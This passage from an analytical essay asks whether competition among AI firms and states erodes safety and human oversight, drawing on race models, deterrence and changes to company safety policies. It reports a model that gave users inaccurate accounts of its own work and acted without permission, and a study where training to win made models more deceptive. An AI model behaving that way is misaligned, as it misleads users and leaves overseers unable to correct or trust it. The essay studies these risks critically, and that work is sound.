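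The model doesn't label its teams as companies or armies. Armstrong and colleagues mention building trust "between nations and groups" as a way to lower enmity, but the same equations apply to every team. Companies and states can therefore differ only in the values entered into the model, and these don't clearly favour either. If nobody knows any team's capability, the chance of disaster depends only on enmity multiplied by the number of teams (e × n). Two superpowers with an enmity of 1 then have a 50 percent chance of disaster, while five companies with an enmity of 0.5 have a 60 percent chance. A race among many companies can therefore be as dangerous as one between two hostile states.

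Whether companies have low enmity is also unclear. For a company that cares only about profit, a rival's complete victory may be as bad as a disaster, since both leave it with nothing. Its employees would probably prefer the rival's victory to a disaster, because they could still benefit from the rival's AI. States might have high enmity if they expect the winner to conquer them.

Armstrong and his co-authors limit enmity to 1, which excludes teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's triumph. That attitude, "Better dead than Red", may be the most distinctively military case. If the simplest formula still holds there, two teams with an enmity of 1.5 would have a 67 percent chance of disaster, compared with 50 percent at an enmity of 1. Such teams might also sabotage each other's safety work, which the model doesn't allow.

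The model has other limits that matter for both kinds of race. In the model, every team has to take part, chooses once and feels the same enmity towards all the others. The model also assumes that precautions slow a team down, and its term "safety" covers all precautions, not just human oversight.

### Why firms might race at a loss

A newer model, from Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), deals explicitly with companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that AGI might cause an existential catastrophe. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely but slows its progress.

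When the industry's resources are split among more firms, each firm spends a larger share on speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Each firm can expect to gain from someone achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, they all keep racing even though each expects to lose.

In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five firms are racing and there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each would lose 100. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 10. A firm with a one-in-five chance of winning can expect to lose 18.4. If it drops out and the danger stays the same, it can expect to lose 20. All five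 would be better off if nobody raced, but no firm gains by dropping out on its own.

This is a more plausible account of a company's behaviour than fear of bankruptcy. It also helps explain how the head of an AI company can sincerely warn about the technology and spend billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a firm which credibly commits to slowing down can lead its rivals to do the same, and that firms may want common rules because these relieve the pressure on all of them. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies made new commitments as part of a proposed slowdown, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Connor Martin warned in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations) that the industry's competing incentives could still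 make a slowdown unlikely.

The remedies differ more between companies and states than the mechanism does. A government can let companies merge, but nobody is in a position to merge two states' armies. A government can also start a cautious public project that encourages private competitors to be more careful, or restrict computing power, though Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when there are few firms, giving each one more resources can reduce the risk because firms spend some of those resources on safety.

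*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the same reasoning further. In a winner-takes-all race, a catastrophe that hits winner and loser alike doesn't affect any racer's decision, however large it is. In Hendrycks's calculation, by contrast, the general's own decision creates the 10 percent danger. Making extinction seem worse would therefore restrain the general, but not a racer who thinks the danger is the same whoever wins. Whether an army or company is deterred thus depends largely on whether it adds to the danger by joining the race.

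Competitors don't necessarily race, even when the danger is shared. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that keep adjusting their speed of development, from a complete pause to full speed. The danger begins when the leading firm's AI becomes more capable than existing safety methods can handle. If the firms are level, both can pause while they are only slightly past that point, but they may race if they get far beyond it. Each pauses because it can see the other pausing. The paper suggests that the model might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

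Armies keep more secrets than companies do, so they may find it harder to slow down together. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing about rivals mostly adds to the danger, but its teams choose only once and can't respond to what they see. Rivals that meet every day are more like the two firms.

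### Nuclear restraint

The history of nuclear weapons is the best available test of whether states take such gambles, and much of it is reassuring. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly. It later accepted defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. Leaders evidently preferred these defeats to the likely consequences of nuclear use. But neither country was fighting for its survival, so these cases are weak evidence of what leaders would do if their country were.

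The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is closer to that. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* cites his estimate as evidence of how far rivalry can push leaders. Those odds are much worse than 10 percent, though nuclear war would not necessarily have meant extinction. Kennedy chose to blockade Cuba when some of his advisers wanted to bomb it, so he was also trying to reduce the risk.

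Luck also helped during the crisis. American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its captain and political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, which would have been enough on any other submarine in the area. Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the whole flotilla and happened to be on board, persuaded the captain to wait for orders. Nuclear powers have often held back, but in this case restraint depended on one man being there. The record is also biased, because nobody would be alive to count a nuclear gamble that had ended humanity.

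### A problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman argue that states would have good reason not to race for superintelligence if they could trust each other. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions but argue that they make winning much less attractive.

A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack before the AI project was finished. AI powerful enough to overwhelm any army would also be disastrous if it escaped control. It would probably have to improve very fast to give a decisive advantage, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Finally, the few people in charge of it could take over their own country.

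In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The table matches the paper's explanation only if each pair lists the second state's result first.) A state does best to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. *The Manhattan Trap* calls this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

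The difference matters because a trust dilemma requires only modest trust. If p is the chance that the other state is holding back, then holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent, so even verification that is far from perfect could be enough.

This result depends on the value of winning alone. If a lone racer got 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be more than 50 percent sure that the other would hold back. If it got more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and trust would no longer help. The danger of a takeover at home makes winning less valuable to most citizens, but it may make winning more valuable to a leader who expects to take over.

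Other researchers disagree about which game-theoretic model fits competition between states. A 2025 report from RAND models the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which states will have an incentive to go faster until they find ways to coordinate. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, summarises work by Roussel and colleagues, who find that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests under certain conditions. They treat whether those conditions hold today as a separate question. The disagreement is mostly about the pay-offs, which nobody has measured.

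Even if Katzke and Futerman are right about superintelligence, their argument gives less reason for hope about ordinary military AI. They think inspectors could monitor a superintelligence project because it would need enormous data centres and be easy to tell apart from civilian work. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail, since military and civilian uses look alike and checking them would reveal too many secrets. Armies are most likely to give up human oversight first in autonomous drones and automated cyberattacks, which would need separate agreements.

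### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks later described another way states might restrain each other in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence that could dominate it, using anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

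This treats states differently from the papers of 2023. In those papers, fear of defeat pushes each state to give its machines more control, and the remedy is for states to agree not to. In the later work, the same fear leads each state to stop its rivals, and because every state knows this, none has much to gain by rushing ahead. The lack of any authority above states, which international relations scholars call anarchy, makes the military race harder to control in the earlier argument. In the later one, it also helps restrain the race, because nobody can prevent a state from threatening its rival's data centres, whereas a company that did this would be committing a crime.

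Hendrycks and colleagues still think leaders might risk extinction if the alternative were losing, so they want deterrence to keep leaders from ever facing that choice. Katzke and Futerman expect much the same attacks but count them as a danger of racing, since a strike on a data centre could start a war. Both views may be right, because nuclear deterrence also worked by making war more frightening.

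The most serious objection is that states may not know when to act. A nuclear explosion or a missile launch is hard to miss, but progress towards superintelligence might come from a better training method, with no visible change to the computers. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, in AI Frontiers, points out that MAIM relies on preventing an AI project from succeeding, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliating after an attack. A state therefore has to recognise the danger before its rival has won, but if it acts too early, it may attack an ordinary commercial project. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, also objects that the proposed red lines are unclear and that states couldn't monitor them.

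Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states would be inclined to sabotage threatening projects anyway, and that the right measures could make the result more stable. This fairly defends trying to manage the stand-off, but it doesn't show that states would recognise the danger in time. The threat of sabotage is also aimed at bids for superintelligence. An army that slowly stopped checking its drones' targets would give its rivals no obvious moment to intervene, and some might welcome its mistakes.

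## Does war remove losers faster than the market does?

Fear of defeat can push leaders to oversee AI weapons less closely, but selection works even if nobody is afraid. Although war is far more violent than commerce, it selects more harshly only if wars remove losers fairly often and the losers lose because of how closely they oversee their weapons.

### Waltz on states and firms

The standard account of selection among states comes from the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who compared the international system to a market in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States under anarchy have to look after themselves, much as firms do, because no higher authority will rescue them. States that do this badly suffer, and others imitate those that do it well.

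John Mearsheimer points out in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) that this account doesn't require leaders to be very rational. Waltz disliked the word "rationality" and assumed that states often ignore the balance of power. The system then punishes those states, while those that follow successful practices "more often rise to the top". This is close to Alchian's account of firms, which could look well adapted without having had foresight.

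Waltz's account combines elimination, in which the loser disappears along with its way of fighting, and imitation, in which the loser survives and changes its ways or onlookers change theirs. As an example of imitation, Waltz cites the Prussian general staff, the corps of trained officers who planned Prussia's campaigns. After Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the main continental powers, including both losers, soon copied the staff system, as did Japan. Britain and the United States didn't, which Waltz attributes to their distance from the immediate contest. Lecture notes on Waltz from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the result as states that behave more alike than their cultures, regimes or histories would suggest.

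Imitation can be quick, but people copy whatever they think won the war. In 1881 the US Army gave its infantry spiked dress helmets in the Prussian style, although the spikes hadn't helped Prussia defeat France. If a country with loosely overseen drones wins a war because it has more shells, its admirers may copy the loose oversight too. Oversight would then decline, even though this wouldn't count as selection for loose oversight by the stricter test in Hendrycks's appendix, because the trait didn't cause the success.

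Waltz himself remarked that few states die while many firms do, and he would have bet on France, and perhaps even Uganda, to outlast Ford and IBM.

### How often states and companies die

The figures support him. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state, even if nobody annexes its land. Fazal's *State Death* (2007) found that nearly half the states of 1816 no longer exist. Linda Kinstler (2026), in the Israeli magazine *Hazman Hazeh*, reports the book's count as 66 of 207 states dead by 2000, most of them violently. The 207 must include every state that existed between 1816 and 2000, not just the states of 1816 as Kinstler says, because the world had only about a third as many states before 1945 as it has now.

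That last comparison comes from *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022), which also reports that from 1816 to 1945 a state disappeared every three years on average, and that about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. With roughly 65 states in existence, one disappearance every three years is about half a percent of states a year.

Fazal (2004) writes in *State Death in the International System* that violent state death "virtually ceases" after 1945. North Vietnam did absorb South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq tried to do the same to Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition drove it out. The American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq also count as state deaths under Fazal's definition, though the United States wanted to topple their governments and didn't claim their land.

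Companies die much more often. The UK's Office for National Statistics recorded 280,000 business deaths in 2024, or 9.8 percent of businesses, the lowest rate since 2016. *Chart of the week* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, gives a slightly higher count for 2025, with 285,245 deaths on a register of 2.76 million. Only 38.4 percent of the British businesses created in 2019 survived to 2024, according to LBC's *Businesses closing at slowest rate since 2016 despite economic gloom*.

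The American figures count establishments, which are usually single workplaces, so a chain that closes one shop adds to the total. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) recorded 310,000 establishment deaths in the second quarter of 2025 and about 1.2 million in the year ending that June.

| Population | Period | Share that dies each year |
|---|---|---|
| States | 1816–1945 | About 0.5% |
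| States, by conquest | Since 1945 | Close to zero |
| UK businesses | 2024 | 9.8% |
| US private workplaces | Year to June 2025 | About 12.9% |
| US private jobs in workplaces that died | Year to June 2025 | About 2.7% |

At the British rate, half of a group of businesses would be gone in about seven years, whereas losing half of a group of states at the pre-1945 rate would take more than 130 years.

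The last row counts jobs instead of workplaces because most businesses that close are tiny. The American workplaces that died in the second quarter of 2025 had employed about three people each, so their closure is weak evidence about the prospects of Google or OpenAI. Counting jobs gives large employers more weight and lowers the rate to 2.7 percent, which is still about five times the rate for states in the more violent period. There are too few leading AI developers to calculate a meaningful death rate for them. Owners also close businesses for reasons such as retirement, so some closures don't select for any particular trait.

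### Who dies, and why

Frequent deaths make a trait more or less common in a population only if the trait affects who dies. Fazal's 2004 analysis found only a weak relationship between a state's power and its survival. Location mattered more. States caught between two rivals were much more likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take the land first. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland this way between 1772 and 1795.

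Diplomatic standing also mattered. African and Asian countries that had only commercial deals with the imperial powers were more likely to die than Latin American and Middle Eastern ones that hosted the powers' embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, an arrangement that often preceded invasion. A state can try to win an embassy, but it can't copy another state's location. If location decides who survives, the covariance between oversight and survival in the Price equation could be close to zero, even if many states die.

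Lemke's *How States Die*, which defines states much more broadly, also finds that strength is unrelated to state death and that victories don't go with longer survival. But according to a review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the book also finds that defeat raises the risk of death. Both findings could hold if losing a war is dangerous but winning one is no safer than staying out. War would then still select against armies that lose, but it wouldn't reward states for seeking out wars to win.

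State death also isn't always permanent. About half the states that died violently after 1816 later came back, and Fazal found that nationalist resistance to the conqueror was an important predictor of which ones did. Poland, for example, returned after more than a century. Former customers very rarely revive a bankrupt company.

War has sometimes worked as selection. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that war made the state, and on his account the larger and stronger states survived. Cederman, Girardin and colleagues, in *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State*, call this a Darwinian logic but say it doesn't extend to the twentieth century. An argument about AI has to rely on how states compete now.

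States still take land from each other. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to conquer parts of states have remained far more common than earlier studies recognised, even as attempts to conquer whole states declined. Before 1945, a challenger often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. Now it more often seizes a small area and hopes to avoid a war, preferring places with few inhabitants and no garrison. This harms the loser, so selection could act even if no state is destroyed. But taking an undefended island shows very little about whether an army would win a battle, and nothing about whether its officers check targets too slowly.

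Whether the lull in conquest will last depends partly on what caused it. Fazal credits a norm against taking territory by force, which the United States helped write into the United Nations Charter and then backed with its power. The danger of nuclear war and growing trade also made conquest less attractive. Altman thinks that better data undermine most of the evidence for the norm's effect, and that conquest declined because war did.

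Under both explanations, the trend could reverse. *State Death* warned that violent state deaths could become common again if American power or preferences changed. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) describes the norm against conquest as already crumbling, and Russia's attempt to take all of Ukraine as the worst recent violation. Selection by elimination among states is therefore weak now, but it could become stronger.

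### Twenty years of trade and one war

Even a contest that hits losers hard may have little effect if it rarely happens. Take again a population in which loosely overseen systems make up 10 percent of deployments, or one for every nine that people oversee strictly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a market multiplies the ratio of loose to strict by 1.05 each year. After n years the ratio is:

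(1/9) × 1.05ⁿ

After 20 years the ratio is about 0.29, so the loosely overseen kind has a share of about 23 percent. Suppose that armies start from the same 10 percent and fight one war in those 20 years. Loose oversight is a great advantage in the war and doubles the ratio, but the ratio stays the same before and after the war. It ends at 0.22, which is a share of about 18 percent.

War has therefore removed losers more slowly than the market has, even though it is deadlier. One war of this kind produces about as much selection as 14 years of market competition, so armies would have to fight one every 14 years to match the market. The great powers have fought each other far less often than that in recent times. Fazal's *Is War in Decline?* (2025) concludes that great-power wars have declined since 1945, but that war in general has not necessarily declined.

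A single war is also an unreliable test. Suppose loose oversight raises an army's chance of beating a stricter one from 50 to 60 percent. The stricter army still wins four wars in ten, and onlookers may then copy its strictness. Such luck can easily decide the one war that everybody studies, but it tends to even out over many firms and many years.

The comparison reverses in a long war where armies adapt every month. If each month multiplies the ratio by the same 1.05, the loosely overseen share reaches 23 percent in 20 months and 39 percent in three years. The war in Ukraine, where both sides keep changing their drones, is closer to this than to the single round in the first calculation. But most great powers are not in such a war, and they can't know in advance how long their next one would last.

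Market selection can speed up too. If AI products went through four rounds of competition a year, with the same advantage in each, the loosely overseen share would be about 85 percent after 20 years. The speed of selection therefore depends more on the length of a round than on whether the competition is military or commercial, and in peacetime commercial rounds are usually shorter.

### What armies learn between wars

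A company that sells a bad product usually finds out within weeks, but an army may wait decades to learn whether its methods work. Until then it relies on exercises, war games and the judgement of its officers. Its suppliers often depend on one buyer, their own defence ministry, so they prosper by meeting its expectations. If the ministry believes that human checks lose wars, weapons without those checks will sell well even if the belief is false.

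British air policy between the world wars shows how wrong military expectations can be. In 1932 the politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the bomber would always get through. Planners later expected a German air attack to kill 600,000 people in 60 days, but bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole of the Second World War. The Royal Air Force also had great faith in its own bombers. In 1941 an official study of photographs from British raids found that only one in three crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it.

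In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), the political scientist Barry Posen compared Britain, France and Germany in the same period. He found that armed forces seldom change their doctrine by themselves, and that civilians step in when they see a growing threat. British ministers pushed for fighters to defend the country because they had a well-founded fear of Germany, while air force leaders preferred bombers. The ministers had no battle results to go on, but the fighters' success in 1940 showed that in this case theirs was the better choice.

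Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), gives more of the credit to officers. He argues that peacetime innovation succeeds when respected senior officers create a path to promotion for younger ones who have mastered a new way of fighting. US Navy pilots gained such a path in the 1920s, when a law reserved command of aircraft carriers for aviators. Such change takes about as long as the younger officers take to rise, which can be a generation.

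Posen and Rosen disagree about who drives change, but in both accounts people choose a doctrine before the enemy has tested it. Peacetime innovation is therefore closer to artificial selection than to natural selection, and the people choosing have to guess what would succeed in a future war. If they score their exercises on speed and leave out the harm done by mistaken strikes, they will tend to select weapons that look better without human checks.

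Armies get some feedback from other people's wars. American officers studied the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours closely and rewrote their doctrine partly in response. War has not clearly declined, so there is usually one to study. But observers have to judge which lessons apply to them, and the winner may have concealed how its weapons made decisions. AI software could also help armies adapt faster, because an army can update a targeting program much faster than it can promote a generation of officers, though it would still be basing those updates on trials and guesses.

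Armies at peace get poor feedback, which weakens the evolutionary version of the race argument for them. It weakens the incentive-based version much less, because that version requires only that each side expects to lose by holding back. Poor feedback can even strengthen the incentive-based version, because exaggerated fears can go uncorrected. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and this belief helped start an American build-up. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead, but the build-up continued and the country went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

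A commander who drops human checks on AI weapons could be making the same kind of mistake. The rival might have kept its checks, or dropped them and become less effective, but a commander who didn't know this wouldn't hold back because of it.

### Who can stop the contest

A government can make all the competing companies in its territory keep a safeguard, so none of them falls behind the others by obeying. If loose oversight has an advantage of 1.05 a round, the withdrawal formula given earlier implies that regulators need to remove only about 5 percent of the loosely overseen systems each round to stop them from gaining share. At the wartime advantage of 2, half would have to be removed each round.

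Governments often use this power well. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the United States passed a law that gradually required tankers visiting its ports to have double hulls. Registering a tanker abroad didn't exempt it, because the rule depended on where the ship sailed. International rules on double hulls followed.

Shipping also shows how companies escape regulation. Many owners register ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia, where taxes are lower and the rules have often been looser. Governments responded by inspecting foreign ships in port, but inspectors see only some ships, and only some of what happens on them. Companies can also influence how officials apply a rule. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification of the 737 MAX on behalf of the American aviation regulator, and the company misled the regulator about the flight-control system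 involved in the plane's two fatal crashes. The regulator had authority over Boeing but relied on the company for much of its information.

States have no such authority above them, but they sometimes restrain each other. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The treaty held for decades, until the United States accused Russia of breaking it and withdrew in 2019. In 1995, governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had made them a normal weapon. The ban has largely held, and having other ways to achieve the same aims probably helped armies accept it.

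The convention against biological weapons did worse. It came into force in 1975 without an inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme. Anthrax escaped from one of the programme's laboratories, at Sverdlovsk, in 1979.

The norm against conquest, if Fazal is right about its effect, is the most impressive case of states showing restraint without a ruler above them. Some governments keep to it because they want no more land, some because they think stable borders serve their interests, and others because they fear punishment. But punishment depends on who the offender is. A coalition expelled Iraq from Kuwait, but none has sent armies to expel Russia, which has nuclear weapons, from Ukraine. As a permanent member of the UN Security Council, Russia can also veto a referral to the International Criminal Court for the crime of aggression. A powerful company can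 lobby against a prosecution or hire excellent lawyers, but it can't veto the prosecution.

Human oversight is also harder to verify than a limit on missiles. Inspectors could count missiles and watch them being cut up, but they can't tell from a weapon how long an officer spent checking its target. A government can require a bank to record who checked its AI's decisions, and fine it if the record is missing. An army could keep the same kind of record for its targeting software, but it would be very reluctant to show it to the enemy, who would learn how the army chooses targets and how long each decision takes.

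## Has competition weakened safety rules at AI companies?

If the race argument is right about companies, they will loosen their safety rules under competitive pressure, and those that keep strict rules will fall behind. Both predictions are fairly easy to check, because leading AI developers publish frameworks describing which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Anyone can compare successive versions, though written rules are only a rough guide to what a company does.

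### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards at a "more protective" level.

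The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its rules, because only a rival's conduct can trigger it. It doesn't show that competition weakened the rules, since the permission has no effect until OpenAI uses it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already had a similar clause. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed this if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to regulate.

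Conditional rules can support caution as well as weaken it, because a developer that will drop a safeguard if its rivals do gives them a reason to keep theirs. In Fernández Domingos and Han's simulations, one such rule prevailed when risk was highest.

But a rule with this exception works better with one rival than with many. Suppose a company has six rivals, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous system without comparable safeguards in a given year. The chance that at least one of them will is about 47 percent (1 − 0.9⁶). If any one rival can trigger the exception, the rule gives little protection when a company has many rivals.

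### What Anthropic dropped and added

Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026. It had described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) leaves that commitment out.

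Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic still recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

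This is very close to Hendrycks's argument, and it comes from a company that had tried to bind itself against such pressure. However, Anthropic adds that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and it kept that sentence in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Anthropic changed its rule in response to a loss it expected but had not suffered. The change is therefore an example of incentive rather than selection, and Anthropic's expectation could be wrong.

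*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes other commitments that Anthropic dropped or weakened along with the pause. Anthropic used to specify protections for two levels of capability beyond its current models, and now does so only for the next level. It had committed to security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, but now only recommends this to the industry. It also no longer promises that, once a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher, it will make a written case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

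Anthropic weakened its promises about future models but kept all its existing protections, including filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. It added a public list of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers unreleased models that pose significant extra risks. It also promised to try to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost.

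The most important change may be to Anthropic's default when it doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under the old policy, it started with strong protections and could lower them if rivals did without. Under the new one, it starts with weaker protections and adds stronger ones if other developers do the same or if it has a clear lead. Developers keep many of their precautions secret, so Anthropic will often be unsure, which now favours the weaker protections.

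Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's update at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that the company won't keep. They also point out that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. They add that it had given the impression that the old promise was binding, despite the exception in a footnote, and had not corrected that impression. If the promise was never firm, dropping it weakened oversight less than the change in wording suggests.

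Anthropic has also changed the thresholds themselves, and not always to loosen them. In February, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons required a model to "significantly help" a team build something far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. By July, the model had to be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which sounds like a looser rule because fewer models would meet it. But the July version also covered less destructive weapons, since the weapon needed only to be about as bad as COVID-19.

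Companies copy cautious rules too. Anthropic was the first to publish a framework of this kind, in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund. These frameworks also became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union, which companies can't rewrite as easily as their own policies. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules (OpenAI 2026). Williams and Freund still worry that other companies will copy Anthropic's retreat without copying its new reports.

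### The model OpenAI did not release

The best evidence against the race argument comes from OpenAI, which wrote the clause about rivals. It had planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but scrapped the release on 28 September. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a new model because of safety.

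The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks from start to finish without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had become worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

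Both faults reduce oversight in the sense used here, because people can't correct an action they don't know about or refuse one they were never asked to approve. The race argument implies that a company under pressure is likely to accept such faults in return for a more capable product, but OpenAI was under pressure and didn't accept them.

OpenAI had already overhauled its safety controls and paused its largest training run in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. It now considered its original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. In November it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. A company has reasons to advertise its caution, so that statement is weaker evidence than a cancelled launch.

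There is little sign that OpenAI lost ground by waiting. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But OpenAI was already behind. Eleven days before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the race and "beating OpenAI at its own game". The delay also lasted only weeks. GPT-6.1 Astra might have put OpenAI ahead for a month, but nobody can check that now.

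Anthropic's position doesn't fit the second prediction well. Karpf, a critic who doesn't want the company trusted to regulate itself, reports that it was leading and had two profitable quarters in a row. The company that published the first safety framework had therefore not fallen behind. But this is only one company, and Alchian's warning about lucky survivors applies to careful firms too. Anthropic had also dropped its pause commitment seven months earlier, so its success doesn't show that a company could have kept that commitment and still led.

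### Moloch's Bargain

Jain's complaint about deception raises the question of whether customers would reward a deceptive model if a company released one. Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University tested a similar question in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). The title refers to an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, whose name writers on collective action problems use for competition that makes people give up what they value.

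El and Zou tested two small open models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for election candidates and social media posts about news articles. Another language model simulated an audience of varied people, who compared competing texts, explained their reactions and chose the one they preferred.

El and Zou then tuned the models in two ways. The first trained a model on the texts that won, and the second also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The researchers had the tuned models compete with the originals and used another language model to look for misbehaviour, such as pitches that made claims the product's description didn't support.

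| Setting | Gain from tuning | Rise in misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

Misbehaviour rose in nine of the ten cases El and Zou compared, even though they had told the models to stay truthful. The models were trained to win, and their dishonesty increased along with their success.

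The increases in misbehaviour are relative, so they can look larger than they are. If 2 in 100 posts contained disinformation before tuning, a 188.6 percent increase would bring that to about 6 in 100. If 10 in 100 sales pitches were deceptive, a 14 percent increase would bring that to between 11 and 12. These starting rates are invented, but they show that most of a tuned model's output could still be honest.

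The experiment also doesn't show whether the lies caused the sales. Tuning could have made the models more enthusiastic, and the enthusiasm could have attracted buyers while the false claims were only a side effect. Hendrycks's stricter test requires the trait itself to help cause success. One way to check would be to test whether a single model's deceptive pitches outsold its honest ones.

The simulated audience is a serious limitation, because a language model that reads two pitches can't buy the product, find that it doesn't work and ask for a refund. Real customers write reviews, and regulators fine companies for false advertising. El and Zou also rewarded only the audience's approval. A company could include honesty in the score, and OpenAI evidently gave honesty some weight when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

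When El and Zou tried to fine-tune one of OpenAI's models on the election task, OpenAI's service rejected the job. This safeguard applies only to OpenAI's models, and anyone can fine-tune an open model at home.

Even with these limits, *Moloch's Bargain* shows that pressure to win can make a model less honest without anybody choosing dishonesty, a step that Hendrycks supported mostly with verbal argument. It doesn't show that the less honest model would keep winning once its customers learned it was less honest.

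### The slowdown of September 2026

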